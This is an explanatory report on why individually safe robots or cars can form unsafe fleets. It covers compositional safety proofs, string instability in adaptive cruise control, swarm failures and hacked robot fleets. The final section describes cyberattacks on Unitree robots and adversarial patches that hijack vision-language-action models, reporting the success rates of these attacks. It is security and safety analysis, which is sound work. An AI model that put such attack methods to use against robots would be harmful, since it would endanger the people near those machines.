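Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Barrier certificates guarantee only safety properties, so robots that have all stopped in a deadlock still satisfy them. Whether a deadlock is dangerous depends on where it happens. A rule about distances between robots doesn't cover blocked fire exits, so an operator who worries about them has to add them to the list of things that must never happen.

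### Guarantees that depend on each other

A car that follows RSS can guarantee that it won't hit the car in front only on the assumption that the car in front won't brake harder than a_max. The car in front guarantees this, provided that others also follow the rules. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each unit has a contract that specifies what it will do if its surroundings behave in a certain way. Engineers check each unit against its own contract, then check that the units' guarantees cover one another's assumptions.

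The contracts also have to be compatible. In a line of three cars, the middle one must brake at 4 m/s² or more when necessary to avoid hitting the car in front, but at no more than 8 m/s² so that the car behind can avoid hitting it. Any rate from 4 to 8 m/s² satisfies both requirements. If a child runs into the road and the middle car brakes at 10 m/s², that is the right response to the child, but it exceeds the limit that the car behind relies on.

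Contracts that depend on each other in a circle may not guarantee safety. Suppose robot A must stay below 1 m/s as long as robot B does, and B must do the same as long as A does. Both robots can speed up at the same instant without violating either contract, because each contract applies only while the other robot is slow.

The argument holds if both robots also start below 1 m/s and each promise reaches slightly further into the future than its assumption. For example, if B has been slow up to now, A will stay slow for the next tenth of a second, and vice versa. Both start slow, so both are slow after a tenth of a second, then after two tenths, and so on. The RSS proof has the same form, because it starts from a safe gap and extends the guarantee to the next phase. Barrier certificates similarly require the robots to start in a safe position.

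This repair doesn't work for guarantees of progress. If A guarantees to move once B has moved, and B guarantees to move once A has moved, both can meet their guarantees by waiting forever. Something outside this circular dependency has to break the tie, such as a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first.

A software change can also make an assumption false, as in Waymo's school-bus fault. A written contract between the old rule about buses and the new predictions might have exposed the mismatch, but only if someone had thought to write down what the rule assumed.

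### One robot with fuel, another with a heater

Two papers from 2026 prove that individually safe components can form an unsafe system. Both are about AI agents, but their arguments are simple enough to apply to physical machines too.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for how they combine. Each rule has the form "if all of these capabilities are present, that becomes possible". A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden outcome.

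The proof needs only three items (u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f) and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A unit with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because the rule requires both. A pair with one of each is unsafe because together they produce f.

For a physical version, let u₁ be a robot carrying a leaking can of fuel, u₂ a robot running a heater, and f a fire. When each is tested alone in an otherwise empty room, u₁ gives off fuel vapour with nothing to ignite it, and u₂ has a hot surface with nothing nearby to burn. Both robots could pass every single-robot fire test and still start a fire when they meet.

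Spera emphasises that an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from one item to another, can't represent this, because an arrow from fuel to fire would mean that fuel alone is enough. If all the rules were single arrows, anything the two robots could reach together would already be reachable by one of them, and testing them separately would be sufficient. The failure arises only because some rules require two or more items together.

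Testing every pair of robots would detect the hazard created by the fuel and the heater, but not a hazard that needs three robots. If the vapour becomes dense enough to burn only when a third robot parks in front of the ventilation grille, every pair will pass the test even though the three robots together are unsafe.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is modest. Logicians already knew the same result, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The paper mainly adds a way to organise the checking. An engineer lists the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets, so checking a new robot only requires comparing the group, with that robot included, against the list.

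The list is difficult to make because the number of sets to consider can be enormous. With 30 capabilities there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which a computer can check very quickly, but more than a billion combinations altogether. Deciding whether one given set belongs on the list is quick, because one can apply the rules to the whole set and then again with each item left out. Spera says that even this step is computationally hard, but that appears to be a mistake. The list is also only as good as the rules, and someone has to realise that fuel and heaters are dangerous together before any program can look for them.

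The model is also too pessimistic for robots. Its capabilities never run out and have no location, so a robot with fuel in Leeds and a robot with a heater in Lisbon would count as an unsafe group. A useful version for a warehouse would have to include distance and time, for instance by counting the group as unsafe only when the vapour and the heater are within five metres of each other.

Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of software agents using several tools contained a step that needed more than one thing at once, so joint requirements are common, at least in software. The figure doesn't show how many of these requirements lead to danger, and nobody has made a similar count for robots.

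### Two agents with matching codes

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result with two families of simple agents that communicate. A sender with number k sends the message k and stops. A receiver with number k runs a dangerous program if it gets the message k, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, because a sender never runs anything and a receiver has nobody to send it a message. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

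Something like this could happen by accident. Suppose one maker's robots broadcast the code 7 when they finish a job, and another maker's lifting robots lower their load when they receive a 7. Neither maker would find the problem by testing its own robots.

Franco and Gershenson then prove that no list of approved agents can exactly pick out the safe pairs. Suppose sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, but sender 1 is unsafe with receiver 1. A list that allows both safe pairs has to include all four agents, so it also allows the unsafe pair.

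The word "exactly" matters because a regulator could still approve all the senders and ban all the receivers. Every approved pair would be safe, but the list would exclude some receivers that would never have met a matching sender. RSS similarly rules out some driving that would have turned out fine, and in return the cars that comply are safe together under the stated assumptions.

RSS and barrier certificates can formally guarantee a group's safety through checks on individual units, because those checks show that each unit follows a rule designed for groups. Showing only that a robot is harmless when alone proves nothing about a group. Spera therefore goes too far in claiming that any system whose parts were checked individually "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety".

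The 2026 theorems refute the claim that safe units always make a safe group, though a single counterexample, such as the overloaded floor, would have been enough. They don't show that any particular fleet is unsafe, or how often dangerous combinations occur. A fleet of identical delivery robots that carry no fuel, run no heaters and take no orders from strangers may have no such combinations.

Franco and Gershenson also consider checking a whole group directly. If the agents have limited memory, this is always possible in principle, because the group has a finite number of possible states. But if each of 20 robots can be in 1,000 states, the group can be in 10^60. They prove that no method of checking is efficient in the worst case, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong. This is true even when each agent is simple enough to check completely in a moment.

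Designers can make real fleets much easier to check than in the worst case by limiting how robots affect one another. The makers in the lifting example could agree on one table of codes, or have their robots ignore messages from other fleets. With the second option, the maker of the lifting robots can test their response to code 7 without knowing anything about the other maker's robots.

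## Faults and disturbances that grow with the number of robots

A car can brake slightly harder than the car in front and still keep a safe distance. But if every car in a long line does this, light braking at the front becomes hard braking at the back. Similarly, one faulty robot can hold back many healthy ones in a group, and a larger group is more likely to contain a faulty robot.

### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

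A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next. Engineers check this with a ratio G, the size of one vehicle's speed disturbance divided by that of the vehicle ahead. If G is the same for every vehicle, the disturbance after n vehicles is G^n times the original.

With G = 1.1, the disturbance is about 6.7 times larger after 20 cars, so a slowdown of 2 km/h becomes one of 13 km/h. After 40 cars it would be 90 km/h, enough to stop traffic on many roads. With G = 0.9, the same 2 km/h slowdown would shrink to about 0.2 km/h after 20 cars. In a test with only two cars, the follower would slow by 2.2 km/h with G = 1.1 and by 1.8 km/h with G = 0.9, and both would look harmless.

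The disturbance grows because cars react late. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, usually aims for a constant time gap, so the target distance shrinks when traffic slows. With a time gap of 0.8 seconds, the target distance shrinks by 2.2 metres when the car ahead slows by 2.7 m/s (6 mph). If the following car reacts so late that the actual distance shrinks by more than that, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to restore the distance, and the next car then faces a larger slowdown. With a time gap of two seconds, the distance could shrink by 5.4 metres before this happened.

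A common model of ACC sets the car's acceleration to

k₁ × (actual distance − target distance) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

where k₁ and k₂ are how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For this model, with a time gap of T seconds and no delays, it becomes

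k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A single car will settle at the right distance behind a car that drives steadily as long as k₁ and k₂ are positive, which is a much weaker condition than the one above.

G also depends on the frequency of the disturbance, because a car may absorb a quick tap on the brakes but amplify a slow change in speed. A line is string stable only if G is at most 1 at every frequency.

### Road tests of cruise control

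Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models of the 2018 model year from two makers. Over more than 1,200 miles of driving, a lead car changed speed in set patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, while the test car followed with ACC switched on. The researchers fitted a model like the one above, with a sensor delay added, to each car's recorded behaviour. The fitted models were string unstable for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest following-distance settings.

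In a test with real cars, seven identical cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC) followed a lead car at 50 mph on the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked more than the one ahead of it, and the last one dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, or by about 23% per car. The fitted mathematical model had predicted weaker growth, so the results for the other six car models may also understate the problem.

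For the model in this line, the left side of the stability condition is 0.59 at the shortest setting and 0.74 at the longest, but stability requires at least 2. The longest setting raised the time gap from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, but the car also reacted only half as strongly to differences in speed, which cancelled much of the benefit. This may partly explain a disagreement between studies. Korbmacher and colleagues cite European tests in which longer time gaps promoted string stability, while Gunter and colleagues found that in most models longer gaps only slowed the growth of disturbances.

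These cars are now eight years old, but later tests mostly support the result. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyses European tests with lines of five and ten cars and also finds that commercial ACC is string unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a road test in which seven cars drove together for almost 500 km, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable. They blame the makers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. This preference makes sense for the passengers of one car, but it makes the ride worse for people further back.

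It's less clear whether ACC is worse than human drivers. In the European tests, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were string stable. But human drivers also create traffic waves. In a 2008 experiment, 22 drivers on a closed loop produced a jam with nothing in the way. Gunter and colleagues warned that the systems they tested might amplify slowdowns less than people do.

Electric cars may do better because they can brake and accelerate more smoothly. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, report over 85% fewer critical safety events for electric cars on ACC than for combustion cars. However, they used older test data and split each line into pairs of cars. Pairs are reasonable for comparing two kinds of car, but they don't show how a slowdown grows over a long line.

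Radio links between cars help more clearly, because a car can start braking before its sensors detect the gap closing. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a test in which four cars were string unstable on ordinary ACC but string stable when connected. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports the same result for four vehicles that each follow two predecessors. Both lines had only four vehicles, and a radio link adds another service that all the cars can lose at once.

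### Automated cars in long lines

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a car-following model to more than ten million short recordings of human-driven and automated cars. They then calculated how a disturbance would pass through lines of 100 vehicles, which are too long to test easily on a road.

The individual values of G were close to 1. But at 10 m/s (36 km/h), in lines with many automated cars in a row, the disturbance grew by a factor of about 3.5 or more in one line out of 20. The corresponding factor was about 1.4 at 20 m/s, and there was almost no growth at 30 m/s. An average G of only 1.013 is enough to produce the growth seen at 10 m/s, and an inspector who tested one car would probably dismiss a 1.3% overshoot as measurement error.

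The order of the cars mattered as well as their number. Automated cars tended to amplify the same slow fluctuations in speed, so the fluctuations grew when these cars drove one behind another, while human-driven cars between them partly interrupted the growth. Robotaxis that leave a depot together would form such a line. But a row of cars that all damp disturbances would smooth traffic more than the same cars scattered among others.

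These figures have several limitations. The recordings mix experimental self-driving cars with production cars on ACC, and many are several years old, so they may not describe current robotaxis. The simulated cars can't change lanes. Lyu and colleagues also find that the growing waves take about a minute or longer to pass, but they fitted their model to recordings cut into four-second pieces, so its results for such slow waves are extrapolations. They recommend testing automated cars with slow, repeated changes of speed, which short tests are likely to miss.

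### Using a few cars to calm the rest

A car with G well below 1 can absorb a wave that other cars have created. In the experiments reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), people drove 21 or 22 cars round a circular track 260 metres long, and one of the cars could switch to a controller designed to damp waves. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which a wave became established after about 90 seconds, forcing every car to brake and accelerate in turn. The wave disappeared soon after the controller took over. It came back when the car returned to human driving, which is good evidence that the controller had removed it.

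A circular track is an easy setting because nobody can enter or leave. On a highway, other drivers can move into the gap a cautious car leaves ahead of it. In November 2022, researchers put 100 controlled cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, expecting them to make up about 1% to 3% of the vehicles. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) covers one of these cars, which drove through the morning rush hour on a 9-kilometre stretch. The paper compares how much speeds varied ahead of the car and behind it, and concludes that the car dissipated a stop-and-go wave. This is encouraging, but with one car on one morning it is hard to rule out that the wave would have faded anyway. Korbmacher and colleagues report that another controller in the same project, tested across the fleet, also improved traffic flow and reduced waves.

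An operator can therefore correct string instability with software, and a fleet with a good controller could make traffic smoother for everyone, including human drivers. But the operator has to test for string instability in long lines of cars, because a car that meets every limit on speed, distance and braking can still have a G above 1.

### Why many robots seem safer than one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by sensing and signalling to their neighbours, without a central controller. Researchers often call swarms robust because the group can lose any one robot and carry on. The k-out-of-n formula puts this into numbers. If a swarm has n robots and needs at least k of them, the probability that enough are still working after time t is

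R = Σ C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of n, and r is the probability that one robot is still working at time t. If robots fail at a steady rate, r = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before a failure.

Suppose M is eight hours and the task needs five robots. After five hours, each robot has a 54% chance of still working. Spare robots seem to help a great deal, since a swarm of ten then has a 71% chance of having at least five working robots, and a swarm of 20 has a 99.8% chance.

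The formula assumes that robots fail independently and that a failed robot simply stops contributing. Shared software undermines the first assumption. Two studies from Bristol showed that a failed robot can do active harm.

### How one robot can anchor a swarm

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, studied a swarm that finds a target and surrounds it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours by short-range radio. When it loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours can still hear that robot. If too few can (typically two or three at most), it assumes it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Once it has more connections, it sets off in a random direction.

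This keeps the swarm together without any robot knowing its own position. A robot that can see the target becomes much more sensitive to lost connections. The robots that see the target therefore move differently from the rest, which draws the whole swarm towards the target.

Winfield and Nembrini listed six types of failure: motors, radio, collision sensors, target sensor, control system and all systems at once. They worked out how each would affect five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and moving towards the target. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. The serious cases all involved a robot that could no longer travel but was still in radio contact with the others.

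A partial failure can be worse for a swarm than a total one. If a robot's motors fail but its radio works, its neighbours still count it as a member of the swarm. When they move on, they begin to lose contact with it, register this as a sign that they are leaving the swarm, and turn back, so the broken robot acts as an anchor. A robot that loses all power causes much less trouble, because its radio falls silent and the others drive round it as they would any obstacle.

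They modelled the reliability of a swarm of N robots as

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

where p₁ is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. The swarm succeeds if it has no anchor and at least one robot is still alive. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, the best size is only three or four robots. Winfield and Nembrini didn't take that number too seriously, because the task needs more robots than that, but it shows that extra robots soon add more risk of an anchor than they remove by serving as spares.

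The first column of figures below shows the chance that the swarm gets stuck if each robot has a 0.1% chance of becoming an anchor per mission and one anchor is enough for that to happen. The other columns show the effect of two possible improvements.

| Robots | One anchor is enough | Robots detect and neutralise 90% of anchors | Swarm can escape one anchor but not two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
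| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 26% |

Detecting 90% of anchors allows a swarm to be ten times as large at the same risk. Being able to escape from one anchor helps a small swarm greatly, but it helps a swarm of 1,000 robots much less because a swarm that size will often have two or more anchors.

The table's figures are based on the assumption that failures are independent, which is pessimistic here. If every motor failure had a cause that affected all the robots at once, a swarm of 1,000 would get stuck on only 0.1% of missions, though every robot would be broken on those missions. Shared causes make stoppages less frequent in systems that a single failure can stop, although they are dangerous for systems that rely on spares.

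*Safety in Numbers* also counts it as an advantage that swarms have no common-mode failure point, because nothing controls them centrally. But identical robots share their software and design, and a flaw in either could be a common-mode failure point. The paper's analysis covers only random hardware faults.

### Trials with ten real robots

One robot acting as an anchor can hold a swarm in place or be dragged along, depending on how hard the other robots pull. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots that had to stay together and move towards an infrared beacon.

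The robots used flashing infrared lights instead of radio. Each robot turned away from others that came too close. If it had not done this for 2.5 seconds, it turned towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. A robot could tell whether the beacon was shining on it but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in the shade, and this small difference pushed the swarm towards the beacon. This required at least five robots.

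The researchers then made robots fail on purpose and measured the swarm's "self-repair time", which is how long it took to leave the failed robots behind. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Average self-repair time |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a failed robot that has no effect on the others) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
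| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

The times varied a lot, so the gap between 328 and 387 seconds could be due to chance, but the gap between 328 and 879 seconds probably isn't. The swarm always escaped from one robot with dead motors, although a healthy robot sometimes stayed behind with it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

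So one anchor was not enough to stop ten robots, and the first column of figures in the earlier table is too pessimistic for this swarm. But two failures often stopped the swarm, even though it could do its task with five robots. Under the k-out-of-n formula with k = 5, the eight healthy robots would have been more than enough.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield went on to ask how large such a swarm could get. Their earlier work had shown that its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, while its diameter grows in proportion to √N. On average, the swarm has to move half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind. A swarm four times as large therefore has twice as far to go at half the speed, so it needs four times as long:

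self-repair time = S × N

The trials with one motor failure give S = 879/10 = 87.9 seconds per robot.

While the swarm is escaping from one failed robot, others may fail. If each robot fails once every M seconds on average, the expected number of failures during one self-repair is about N × (S × N)/M, which grows with the square of N. Based on the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can cope if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, and this allowance grows only in proportion to N. The expected failures overtake it at

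N = 0.1 × M/S

The estimate uses eight hours for M, the mean time between failures, based on a study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. This gives a limit of about 33 robots. The full calculation uses the k-out-of-n formula with k set to 90% of N, meaning that at least 90% of the robots must be working.

| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
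|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | Below 0.01 |

Raising the robots' mean time before failure from eight to 24 hours increases the size at which the swarm is 90% reliable from about 20 robots to about 70.

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they extrapolate from ten robots to 80. The model also treats every failure as a motor failure, the worst case, although the eight-hour figure covers failures of all kinds. If only a quarter were motor failures, the limit would rise from 33 robots to about 130. The reliability figures err in the other direction for long missions, because each covers only one self-repair time and a long mission contains many. Winfield (2015) makes clear in the lecture slides *From robot swarms to ethical robots* that the 10% allowance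 applies within one such period.

The general argument is stronger than the numbers. If a failed robot holds up its neighbours, and a larger group takes longer to get away from it, then at some size robots will fail faster than the group can recover. This doesn't apply to robots that work separately, such as delivery robots on different streets, because a robot whose motors fail doesn't hold back the others.

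### Finding and removing faulty robots

The simplest remedy the trials suggest is to turn partial failures into complete ones. A robot that detected that its motors had failed could switch off its signals, so that the others would treat it as an obstacle. On the figures above, it would delay the swarm by about one minute instead of nine. But the robot has to detect its own fault, or its neighbours have to detect it and ignore its signals. Bjerknes and Winfield compare this to an immune system and argue that large swarms will need one.

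*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) found in simulations that switching robots off has a drawback of its own. Groups of five, ten or 20 wheeled robots fetched items across a 10-by-10-metre arena while dirt and wear gradually weakened their motors and sensors. One strategy shut down a faulty robot where it stood, and another sent it back to base while it could still drive. Under both strategies, a replacement normally took over.

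The robots that shut down became obstacles. Other robots spent longer nearby while finding a way around them, so they were more likely to fail there too, and the obstacle grew. In narrow corridors, shut-down robots sometimes blocked the way completely. When an automatic detector identified the faults, groups that recalled their faulty robots early usually collected 64% to 209% more items than groups that shut them down. The exceptions were a 950% increase from a very low base and a 60% decrease for five robots that had to form a chain to find their way.

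Much of that advantage came from the detector, which acted too early for the shutdown strategy. When O'Keeffe gave the shutdown strategy ideal timing, the two strategies usually came within a few per cent of each other. Early recall still lets the operator get the robots back. But it works only for faults that develop slowly, because a robot whose motors fail suddenly can't drive back.

O'Keeffe's detector compares each robot's recent behaviour with that of the others and treats unusual behaviour as a sign of a fault. This makes sense when robots wear out at different times. But if a bad update slowed every robot by the same amount, the slowness would look normal and the detector would probably miss it. An operator would also need a fixed standard, such as the speed of a new robot.

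Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, propose measuring whether a faulty robot is worse than a missing one by comparing a swarm that contains failed robots with a smaller swarm of healthy ones. In their example, 25 simulated warehouse robots deliver 39 items in a requested order within 500 seconds.

This total did not fall when two robots couldn't communicate or couldn't pick anything up. It fell to 15 when two robots could pick items up but not deliver them, compared with 35 when two robots were removed. The faulty robots could hold on to the next item in the order, and the other robots couldn't deliver anything until that item arrived. One such robot made no difference in the test, so a trial with a single fault would not have revealed the problem.

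The same simulation shows that crowding can limit a swarm even when no robot is broken. Ten robots delivered 18 items, 100 delivered 74 and 150 delivered only 69. Milner and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the number of robots, the type of failure and the size of the space whenever they call a swarm robust or scalable. This is also good advice for warehouse operators, who may learn little about the safety of a floor with 150 robots by testing it with 25.

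### What a local fault cost at Ocado

A fault can also affect other robots without any signals passing between them. The fire that followed the collision of three robots at Ocado's warehouse in 2021 damaged only a small part of the grid but led to the evacuation of the whole building. The disruption therefore depended much more on the size of the site than on the number of robots that had collided.

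When a fault in one robot can stop the whole site, the average loss grows faster than the fleet. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a fire, and each fire stops the whole site for a day. A site with 1,000 robots would average one fire every 100 years and lose an average of ten robot-days a year. With 2,000 robots at the same site, fires are twice as frequent and each one stops twice as many robots, so the average loss is 40 robot-days a year. To keep the loss per robot the same, the operator would have to halve each robot's chance of starting a fire or make sure that a fire stops only half the site.

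## Attacks that spread through a fleet

An attacker can choose the trigger, the timing and the number of units affected, whereas a random fault stops only the robots that happen to encounter its trigger. Failure rates from ordinary operation are therefore a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

Suppose a district has 1,000 street blocks, and three of them are the only ways out. If a fault stops 100 cars on 100 random blocks, the chance that they close all three exits is about 1 in 1,000. An attacker who controls the cars can close the exits with only three cars, and can wait for an evening when the fire brigade is busy.

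An attacker can also remove the limits that make a unit individually safe, because software enforces many of them. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds.

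An attack can reach many units through a central point such as an update server, by spreading from one unit to the next, or by exploiting a weakness in an AI model that many kinds of robot share.

### Through the centre

Anyone who controls a fleet's update server or dispatcher, or has the right staff passwords, can send instructions that every connected unit accepts as genuine. An attacker has no reason to spread an update over days, as an operator may do to catch mistakes.

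In April 2025, Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). It said that newer models, such as the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, were unaffected. A US congressman called the weakness intentional, which contradicts Unitree's account. In either case, the key to one outside service gave access to customers' robots.

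Update files are another central point of attack. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-1442* records weak protection of these files across Unitree's current models as of February 2026. At that time, nobody had publicly documented a way to subvert the update process itself.

### From one unit to the next

Some attacks need no central server, because each compromised robot can attack others. The branching ratio R is the average number of further units that each compromised unit reaches. If a compromised robot stays active for T days, meets m new robots a day and succeeds with a fraction p of them, then

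R = m × T × p

For example, a compromised warehouse robot that meets four new robots a day, infects one in ten of them and stays active for five days has an R of 2. If staff isolate it after two days, R falls to 0.8.

When R is below 1, each round of the attack compromises fewer units than the last, until the attack dies out. One compromised unit then leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) compromised units, including itself. When R is above 1, the attack can take over a large fraction S of the fleet, given by the earlier equation for failures spreading among software agents, S = 1 − e^(−RS). S is also the probability that an attack starting from one unit spreads widely. It may instead die out early if the first few robots happen to pass it to nobody.

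| R | Average number of units compromised | Chance of a large outbreak from one unit | Share of the fleet it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | None | – |
| 0.8 | 5 | None | – |
| 0.95 | 20 | None | – |
| 1.2 | Grows with the fleet | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | Grows with the fleet | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | Grows with the fleet | 94% | 94% |

An attacker can improve the odds by starting from more than one unit. At R = 1.2, an attack that starts from ten units has a 98% chance of spreading widely.

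The equation assumes that any robot can reach any other. Robots that attack over short-range radio can reach only their neighbours, so an outbreak might take over the robots in one warehouse and spread no further. For robots in private homes, R could be close to zero even if they are all vulnerable.

#### The Unitree disclosure

On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a weakness in the wireless link that owners use to set up several Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who learned the keys from one robot could use them on the others. The weakness gave an intruder complete control, and the researchers said that a compromised robot could find and compromise others nearby without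 human help.

NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes that a dog-shaped robot and a humanoid share firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) derived from one codebase. An analyst who grouped the robots by body shape would have missed this coupling factor.

Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, also pointed out that an intruder could stop a robot from installing new firmware, so fixes sent over the network would no longer reach it.

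Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. In July, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a timeline from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix this weakness.

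The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, so it showed that the weakness was real but not how far an attack would spread. In 2026, Laflamme went further and reported new weaknesses in the G1 that a compromised robot can use against others in radio range. But Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room, which can't measure R because the compromised robot had only one other to reach.

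The company responded better this time. Paganini reports that it fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Weaknesses in the robot itself take longer to fix. As of late August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware release had fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

Other robot makers may be as careless as Unitree. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found ten weaknesses in the Go2 and its app and cloud services, including built-in keys and poor checks on who owns a robot. They suspect similar problems are common across the industry, although they studied only one product. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A more expensive robot may have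 no published weaknesses only because few outsiders have looked for them.

### Through a shared AI model

Robots of different brands can share a weakness even if they have no server or radio link in common. Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which choose the robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually build these by adapting one of a few public models that handle images and text, and the adapted model can keep the original's weaknesses.

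Researchers test this with adversarial patches, small patterns that a computer has optimised to confuse a model when placed in its camera's view. They create a patch using one model, then measure how often other models complete their tasks with the patch in view. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both created patches using versions of OpenVLA, an open model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used only the public model that OpenVLA descends from. All the figures below come from simulated object-handling tasks.

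| Study | Model under attack | Success without a patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A close relative of OpenVLA | 98% | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | π0, a different design | 92% | 86% |
| Fu and colleagues | Three other versions of OpenVLA | 71% | 0.1% |
| Fu and colleagues | Four versions of UniVLA | 95% | 26% |
| Fu and colleagues | Four versions of CronusVLA | 92% | 79% |
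| Pang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 69% | 36% |

A patch made for one model can almost completely disable closely related models, but its effect on other designs ranges from severe to slight. Fu and colleagues think the attack transfers to other designs because all these models need to find the robot's own arm in the image. Pang and colleagues found that the weakness inherited from a parent model nearly vanished in some models, particularly where further training had changed how they represented images.

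Part of the damage comes simply from blocking some of the model's view, whatever the patch's pattern. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, a plain grey patch of the same size, covering 5% of the view, reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 48%. That is more than half of the total drop, so this model was fragile even to a harmless obstruction.

Much less evidence comes from physical robots. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks on a real robot, three times each, and it failed every time with a patch in view. They present this as a qualitative check, and nine attempts can't support a precise failure rate. Their paper also has results headed "physical", but those come from simulator tests of patches made with a model trained on recordings of real robots. Fu and colleagues report only simulations, and Pang and colleagues add still photographs of real scenes. *Defending Vision-Language-Action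 Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence in simulation and on a real arm, and that defence also uses the robot's sense of its own position.

These studies also count failed tasks, not injuries, so a robot that drops a bowl counts the same as one that swings its arm into a person. None of the studies tested a fleet. A patch affects only the robots that can see it, so one on a warehouse wall might stop every robot that passes but none in the next building. An attacker who wanted to reach more robots would have to put up more copies.

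### How many stopped cars would divide Manhattan

Whichever route an attacker uses, the harm depends on how many units it takes to do serious damage. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates this number for a simple attack that makes many internet-connected cars stop in place at the same moment.

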